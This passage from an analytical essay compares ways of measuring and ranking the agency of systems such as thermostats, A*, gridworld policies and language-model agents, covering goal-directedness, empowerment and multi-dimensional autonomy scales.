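Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MacDermott and colleagues' result about things a system can't affect may cover the stone. They doubt that it covers the black hole, because the mouse's moves lead to different squares before it reaches the hole. The wording of the result may leave this case open, but the proof covers it, because it uses only the fact that every policy achieves the same expected utility, which is also true of the black hole. A utility function that gave more points for arriving sooner would be a different goal, under which the moves would differ in value and the score could be above zero.

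Rajcic and Søgaard also reply that in a grid without cheese, zero is the highest score any behaviour can get. They conclude that a score of zero doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal, and that all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. But the scores are equal because they are all zero, so on this measure none of the behaviours is goal-directed toward the cheese at all.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score of zero can mean two different things. A mouse that searches every corner for cheese and a mouse that doesn't care about cheese both score zero if the grid has none. They suggest that Everitt and colleagues' method, which compares a system's performance with what its abilities would allow, might help. But in an empty grid, random behaviour, actual behaviour and full use of the mouse's abilities all produce the same amount of cheese, so the formula gives 0 divided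 by 0. To tell the two mice apart, the experimenter would have to put cheese in the grid on some trials. If agency is a capacity, a system can have it even in an environment that gives it no chance to show it.

### How finely to specify a goal

It is harder to say exactly what a system's goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, wants to eat it now or claim it for later, or only wants to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. An observer can always add another condition to a goal, and 20 optional conditions allow more than a million different goals.

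Experiments can answer some of these questions. A thermostat's goal could be to keep the room near 68 degrees or to keep its own sensor near 68. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heater goes off while the room gets cold, which fits the goal about the sensor. An experimenter could likewise offer the mouse a different cheese, or let it eat before the trial.

Experiments can't distinguish between every pair of possible goals. "Keep the sensor near 68" and "keep the sensor near 68 until the year 3000" predict the same behaviour until the year 3000, so both goals give the thermostat the same score in every test that anyone can carry out. This leaves the goal partly unspecified, but it is still coherent to ask whether the thermostat is goal-directed. Where the scores do differ, as they did for wide and narrow goal regions in CliffWorld, the observer can report which goal each score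 refers to.

Looking inside a system may not settle what its goal is either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, and the classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks can pursue the same goal in so many ways that the goal leaves no distinctive trace. This is weak evidence about agents, because networks that sort points into two groups don't steer anything. Mini and colleagues, by contrast, found channels that tracked the cheese in the network they studied, and used them to redirect the mouse.

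Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that systems often react to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and one may even move away from the cheese as a bluff. The calculation needed grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes goal-directedness hard to calculate, as many meaningful quantities are.

They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score reflects how well an observer's model fits the system. They are still open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. Their conclusion is therefore a version of the claim that agency is relative to the observer. To show that the concept is incoherent, they would need a case where the measure gives no consistent answer even after an observer has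 specified the goal, the variables and the model.

### Excluding trivial goals

Changing a system's circumstances rules out many of the goals that fit its ordinary behaviour. Suppose Abel and colleagues' broken thermostat is stuck at a level of heating that happens to keep the room at 20 degrees in today's weather. If someone opens a window, the room cools and the broken thermostat does not respond, whereas a working one turns up the heat. "Set the room to 20 degrees" therefore describes the broken one poorly. The rock fails similar tests. It stops at a barrier even if there is a gap beside it, and it would stay still even if an observer resolved to believe it was a rock only if it moved to the left.

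Kenton and colleagues based their definition of an agent on tests of this kind. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adapts it to define "functional agency", which concerns what a system does, not whether it has experiences.

One kind of trivial goal passes every test. The broken thermostat may have the goal of giving exactly the commands it gives, and it will achieve that goal whatever anyone does to the room. This is the version of the triviality objection that threatens the idea that agency comes in degrees, because every deterministic system gets the maximum MEG with respect to its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by letting the observer define goals only over other variables, such as the room's temperature. They mention a penalty for complicated goals as an alternative.

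Such a penalty depends partly on the language used for the descriptions. Switching languages can change the length of any description by up to a fixed number of bits, so the choice of language matters most for very simple systems. A thermostat's rule and its goal have descriptions of nearly the same length, and a change of 15 bits could easily switch which is shorter. The same change would make no difference for AlphaGo's policy network, whose numbers take millions of bits to list, while the rules of Go and the goal of winning take perhaps a few thousand.

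The observer must also restrict what counts as a description without a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's trivial explanations are short because they can contain the shortest program for a policy, and that program may compute the best way to reach a goal. Orseau and colleagues avoided this problem in their grid experiment by considering only simple devices.

### Relative but measurable

A property can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective, although Kagan and colleagues argue that this dependence would make agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself" and not an objective feature of anything. For example, a passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 has a velocity of 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and anyone with the right instruments can check them. In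 the same way, everyone who accepts a particular boundary, set of variables and goal should calculate the same MEG for a thermostat.

Kagan and colleagues' own test also depends on the choice of frame. They require an agent to belong to their highest class, whose members change their own rules. Suppose a resident turns up the thermostat's dial whenever she feels cold. If the system's boundary encloses only the thermostat, the resident changes the rule from outside, and the thermostat fails. If the boundary encloses the resident too, the system changes its own rule and passes. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between a system and its environment can be fuzzy, especially when one system is inside another.

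The comparison with velocity has limits. Physicists can convert a velocity from one frame to another, but nobody has a similar rule for agency. A change of frame can also reverse an order, which matters more for ranking systems by agency. Suppose two cars travel along a road at 30 and 20 metres per second. Relative to a third car travelling the same way at 35, they move backwards at 5 and 15, so the slower car on the road is the faster one in this frame.

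Rankings of agency can also reverse depending on where the observer draws the system's boundary. A* on its own changes nothing outside the computer, so it ranks below a thermostat in its effect on the world. If the system also includes a driverless car that follows A*'s routes, it can take someone across a city, and most people would rank it above the thermostat.

All observers moving at constant velocity agree on how quickly a car is speeding up. Similarly, some rankings of agency might hold in every reasonable frame. This claim would be empty if "reasonable" only meant "giving the ranking we expected". A better standard would exclude frames that give false predictions when someone intervenes on the system, and frames in which a system's goal is to do whatever it does.

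A satnav that reruns A* after every wrong turn probably ranks at least as high as a single run of A* in every frame that meets this standard. Both give the same route until the driver makes a wrong turn, when only the satnav gives a new one. This holds whether the observer draws the boundary around the program or around the whole car.

Whether the self-correcting thermostat steers better than an ordinary one depends on whether the observer's tests include more miswired heaters or more open windows. The self-correcting thermostat swaps its two commands if "on" seems to cool the room, which lets it correct for a miswired heater. But if someone opens a window during a blizzard, the room gets colder even though the heater is working. The self-correcting thermostat then swaps its commands by mistake and turns the heater off, while the ordinary one keeps heating.

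## Whether the measures agree on one ordering

Observers who agree on a reference frame may still rank systems differently if they use different measures. The table below compares the test systems, including both forms of the language model. P marks a cell based on a published result or verdict, and R marks one based on reasoning from a published definition. "Undefined" means the measure has no value for that system until someone adds something, such as a goal.

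| Measure | Thermostat | A* | Frozen gridworld policy | Bare language model | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal explains it better than a direct rule | Near tie (P) | Near tie (R) | Less so with each repeated run (R) | Undefined | Probably (R) |
| MEG per decision | 0.69 nats (R) | 6.9 nats with 1,000 routes (R) | 0.69 to 1.39 nats (R) | Uninformative (P) | Possibly intractable (P) |
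| Recovers from a disturbance | Yes (P) | Only if rerun (R) | Yes (R) | Undefined | If it checks its results (R) |
| Adapts to a change in consequences | No (P) | If its map shows it (R) | No (P) | Undefined | If told or if it notices (R) |
| Looks ahead when it runs | No (R) | Yes (P) | No (R) | In some tasks (P) | In some tasks (P) |
| World model | None needed (R) | The map it receives (P) | None needed (R) | Learned, extent unclear (R) | Partial map decoded (P) |
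| Uses its full ability | Yes (R) | Yes (R) | Yes (R) | Undefined | Often not (P) |
| Learned from later effects | No (R) | No (R) | Yes (P) | No (P) | If trained on whole tasks (R) |

A row for self-maintenance would have "no" in all five columns, so it couldn't affect the order. Because 22 of the 40 cells rest on reasoning, the table compares definitions more than measurements. The published results also come from different experiments. The entry "often not", for example, comes from Everitt and colleagues' block-building tasks, which used models from early 2025 or earlier.

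The bare language model is the hardest to place, because it has no obvious goal and its output changes nothing by itself. Where a score is missing because the output has no consequences, an observer could score the model zero, since a system has zero MEG with respect to anything it can't affect. But a zero for using its full ability would be unfair, because nobody has given the model a task on which to use it.

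### Pairs whose order reverses

The thermostat and the gridworld policy both rank above A* on recovering from a disturbance, but below it on adapting to a change in consequences and on looking ahead.

The language-model agent ranks above or below each of the three simpler systems depending on the measure. It can adapt when the consequences of its actions change, unlike the thermostat and the policy, and it can recover from a disturbance without anyone restarting it, unlike A*. But it ranks below all three on how fully it uses its abilities.

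The thermostat and the gridworld policy are a closer case. The policy scores at least as high in nats, it learned from the later effects of its steps, and the two systems tie in five other rows. The thermostat ranks higher only in the first row, which gives the probability that a system is an agent, not its degree of agency.

### Dominance

One system dominates another if it meets Dung's condition for having more agency: at least as high on every feature and higher on at least one. If system A has scores aᵢ and system B has scores bᵢ, and A dominates B, then

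Σ wᵢaᵢ > Σ wᵢbᵢ

for any positive weights wᵢ. People who disagree about how much each feature matters will therefore still agree on the order. If each system leads on some feature, someone can put either of them first by giving enough weight to a feature on which it leads.

In the table, the language-model agent dominates the bare model on the rows where both have a value. The gridworld policy dominates the thermostat if the observer drops the first row. But it would no longer do so if the observer added a row for effects on the physical world, because the thermostat heats a real room and the policy only moves around a grid. Adding a row for how easily someone can give a system a new goal would have the same effect, because the thermostat scores higher on it.

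Leaving features out of a comparison can make one system dominate another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't rate thermostats, but their definitions suggest level 1 for autonomy, goal complexity and generality. Their efficacy levels depend on the size of a system's impact and the kind of environment it acts in. Even a constrained impact on the physical world counts as level 3, so a thermostat would get that level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools has the same level for efficacy and higher levels on the other three dimensions, so it dominates the thermostat. These dimensions leave out how reliably a system sticks to its goal, the feature on which the thermostat does best.

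### Accounts with several dimensions

Dung argues that no single feature can do everything people want from the concept of agency, and he gives each of his five dimensions a minimal form and a fuller one. A chess program is minimally goal-directed because attributing goals to it helps predict its moves. To be goal-directed in the fuller sense, a system must represent how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and use both to choose its actions. A system that has only learned which action to take in each situation acts out of habit instead.

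Experimenters can distinguish habit from goal-directed action in animals by making a reward less valuable and checking whether the animal still works for it. The frozen gridworld policy would fail this test because it would keep going to the exit even if the exit no longer earned any points. A* does better because it calculates its route from the road lengths and destination it is given.

Dung's planning dimension and planning depth both measure planning, but they rank A* and a reinforcement-learning policy that never looks ahead in opposite orders. Dung's dimension counts only a learned sensitivity to what will be useful later, so the policy has some planning ability. A* can compare thousands of routes but has learned nothing, which implies a score of zero. Planning depth gives A* a high score and the policy zero.

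In Dung's account, a system that isn't goal-directed can't score on any other dimension of agency. A robot that chose its movements at random would act without help and affect its surroundings, but it wouldn't be an agent. Dung attributes the goal of accurate text prediction to large language models, so even a bare model counts as goal-directed. But it has no autonomy or efficacy, because it needs a prompt to start and a person to act on its text.

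Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, chose four characteristics that they associate with increasing agency:

- Underspecification is how far a system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
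- Long-term planning is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

In a literature review done with a search engine, a person types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic. WebGPT, an early language model that could search the web, could do part of this work.

Chan and colleagues add that the characteristics increase agency "particularly in combination", which suggests that adding the scores might be a mistake. Suppose a factory robot scores 0 for underspecification, 4 for directness, 4 for goal-directedness and 1 for planning, while a research assistant program scores 2 on each. The robot leads by 9 to 8 if the scores are added, but the assistant leads by 16 to 0 if they are multiplied. Chan and colleagues would presumably prefer the second result, since they describe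 many factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* aims to separate agency from intelligence, which most tests of AI agents mix together. Its three dimensions of agency are preference rigidity (keeping the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (proceeding without repeatedly asking for guidance) and goal persistence (changing strategy when an obstacle blocks the goal). The paper proposes training probes to read each dimension from a model's internal numbers, then shifting those numbers to raise or lower that dimension. It doesn't test whether this works. The method also couldn't rank a language model against a thermostat, because a thermostat has no such numbers.

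Accounts can disagree about what counts as more agency on a dimension such as preference rigidity. A system that never changes its preferences gets the highest score for rigidity, but the top level of *The Autonomous Agency Scale* is for systems that set and revise their own goals. Weighting the dimensions differently can't resolve this disagreement, because the same change in a system could raise its score on one account and lower it on the other.

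### How weights change a ranking

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* scores systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, once for when the system is in use and once for when it is idle. Claude Code, a programming agent, averages 2.29 in use and 0.57 when idle. ChatGPT averages 1.57 in use and 0.86 when idle, partly because it can do research overnight and run scheduled tasks. Which of the two has the higher combined score depends on how much weight idle periods get.

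| Weight on idle periods | Claude Code | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.29 | 1.57 |
| 50% | 1.43 | 1.21 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 100% | 0.57 | 0.86 |

The order changes at a weight of five-sevenths, or about 71%. If the weights were proportional to time, Claude Code would rank higher for someone who used both systems 12 hours a day, and ChatGPT would rank higher for someone who used them six hours a day. The paper keeps the two averages separate and treats the right weighting as an open problem. It also acknowledges that averaging assumes equal gaps between levels, which nobody has established. One person assigned all the scores, mostly from public documentation.

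### One ladder for everything

Some researchers place systems on a single series of levels. Kokotajlo (2022), in *Why agents are powerful*, continued a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The previous post had sorted algorithms into six levels, each more powerful and more expensive to run than the last:

1. The system responds to its surroundings in ways that worked for its ancestors.
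2. It learns from what has worked for it before.
3. It copies similar systems that have succeeded.
4. It imagines several plans and chooses the one with the best imagined result.
5. It learns from experience how to do its thinking.
6. It improves its thinking by copying others or by imagining how a new method would turn out.

In a quick guess, one commenter put AlphaZero at level 5, most humans at level 4 or 5, and GPT-3, an early large language model, at level 4 with the right prompting. Kokotajlo had expected humans to be at level 6. After discussion, they agreed that level 6 combined two abilities of unequal difficulty and should be split.

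Placing AlphaZero above GPT-3 is reasonable if systems are ranked by how they choose their actions, but AlphaZero only plays board games, while GPT-3 could attempt almost any task involving text. The test systems also don't meet the ladder's levels in order. A* compares possible routes, which is level 4, but it doesn't learn from its past or copy anyone, so it skips levels 2 and 3. The gridworld policy learned its table, which is level 2, but it has followed a fixed rule since training ended, which is closer to level 1.

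*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper treats the level as something developers can choose even when an agent's capabilities are fixed. A thermostat's owner is an observer for most of the year, so the thermostat would reach the top level, above a language-model agent that asks for approval before it buys a train ticket. The levels therefore can't serve as a general scale of agency, though this isn't a fault in them, since they are meant for AI agents.

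### Empowerment

Empowerment gives a number instead of a level. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, define it as the channel capacity between a system's actions A and its later observations O:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O).

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the action gives about the observation, and p(a) is the probability of choosing action a. If each action has a predictable result, the maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the system can tell apart.

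Wilson and colleagues calculate it for a simulated agent in a maze with three possible moves. Left and right lead to traps, one with cheese and the other with an electric shock, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The third move leads to a cue that shows where the cheese is.

| Stage | Distinguishable results | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In a trap | 1 | 0 bits |
| At the start | 2 | 1 bit |
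| After seeing the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits |

At the start, left and right count as one result because each offers a 50% chance of cheese. Wilson and colleagues describe the three values as low, intermediate and high agency, but all three belong to one agent at different points in one task. Someone who locks themselves in a cupboard has fewer options, but we wouldn't usually say they have become less of an agent in general.

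The formula also ignores which action the system would take. A thermostat that can make the room noticeably warmer or cooler has 1 bit of empowerment, whether it follows its usual rule or acts at random. Suppose an engineer adds 32 coloured lights that the thermostat can switch on one at a time, and a sensor that tells them apart. The thermostat can then produce 64 different results, so it has 6 bits, although it controls the temperature no better.

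A large repertoire has the same effect in the other test systems. A* has zero empowerment because the routes it returns don't affect its later inputs. The gridworld policy has 2 bits of empowerment in the middle of its grid, where four moves lead to four cells. A language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary that adds each token to its own input has 15.6 bits per step, and a program that printed those tokens at random would have just as many.

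Wilson and colleagues consider a version that allows for the agent's preferences, but it would give an agent that always seeks the cheese a score of zero at every stage. MEG would give that agent a high score. In MacDermott and colleagues' example of a mouse in a corridor, suppose an observer who knows where the cheese is calculates how much information the mouse's actual choices give about where it ends up.

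| Chance that the mouse goes toward the cheese | Information from its actual choices | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The two numbers add up to 1 bit in every row, so the two measures rank these mice in opposite orders, whatever units are used.

Another difficulty is that empowerment depends on how finely someone describes the observations. In a standard software version of the maze, with 24 possible observations, every first move already leads to different observations, so empowerment is at its maximum from the start. Wilson and colleagues therefore suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about. This would exclude the thermostat's coloured lights, but it would require knowing the agent's goal.

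Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use a related measure that averages over the actions an agent actually takes. They estimate it from written records of language-model agents playing simple games, browsing websites and using tools. In one grid, the agent's empowerment was very low when boxes trapped it between two squares, higher when it had an open route, and higher still when it could push the boxes.

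Agents with more empowerment also tended to perform better on tasks. Theory partly predicts this, because an agent that can reach many states will do well on average if rewards are equally likely to be anywhere. In the grid experiments, the researchers gave the agent random goals and left those goals out of the empowerment calculation. An agent that reliably went wherever they sent it could therefore have high empowerment, while one that always went to the same square would have none. Song and colleagues present empowerment as a stand-in for general capability, and their results support that use better than its use as a measure of agency.

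### What would justify a single number

The simplest way to get one number is to identify agency with one feature. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues interpret agency as goal-directedness, meaning that a system acts as if it were trying to steer the world in a particular direction. Under that definition, MEG alone could measure agency. But someone who thinks that planning or independence is also part of agency has no reason to accept the definition.

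Evidence that the features rise together would be a better justification. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so psychologists can summarise many tests with one score. If systems that scored higher on one feature always scored at least as high on the rest, the choice of weights would hardly matter.

Living things offer some support for a single ordering. Dung notes that even bacteria have minimal goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, whereas artificial systems can have one of these without the others. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* makes a similar comparison on eight dimensions, using rough estimates. It rates a video recommender trained by reinforcement learning high on goal-directedness and fairly high on learning, but low on embodiment and the ability to reflect on its goals. A single score that worked well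 for animals might therefore work badly for machines.

Across the six systems in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, average scores for use and for idle periods have a correlation of 0.89. The correlation falls to 0.46 without Airi, a companion program that scores much higher than the rest. Airi's developer also assigned the scores. Six systems are too few to settle whether the two averages rise together, and a convincing study would need independent raters and a much wider range of systems.

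The purpose of a comparison could also justify a single number, by determining how much weight each measure gets. Some purposes require only a cut-off. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, used Chan and colleagues' four characteristics to decide which products to include in a public database. They left out systems that were not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o and listed 67 others, without needing to rank the 67 against each other.

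*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* suggests that insurers could charge more for systems with more agency. With enough claims data, an insurer could estimate how much each feature adds to expected losses and use those estimates as weights in a single score. That score would measure risk rather than agency, so a thermostat model that caused many fires could rank above a careful language-model agent.

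The measures can also need different weights for different purposes. Dung suggests that autonomy, efficacy and planning all affect how dangerous an AI system could be, while the ability to reflect on and endorse one's own interests may be what makes those interests matter morally. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, have very little efficacy in Dung's sense, which limits the harm they could do but doesn't make their interests matter less.
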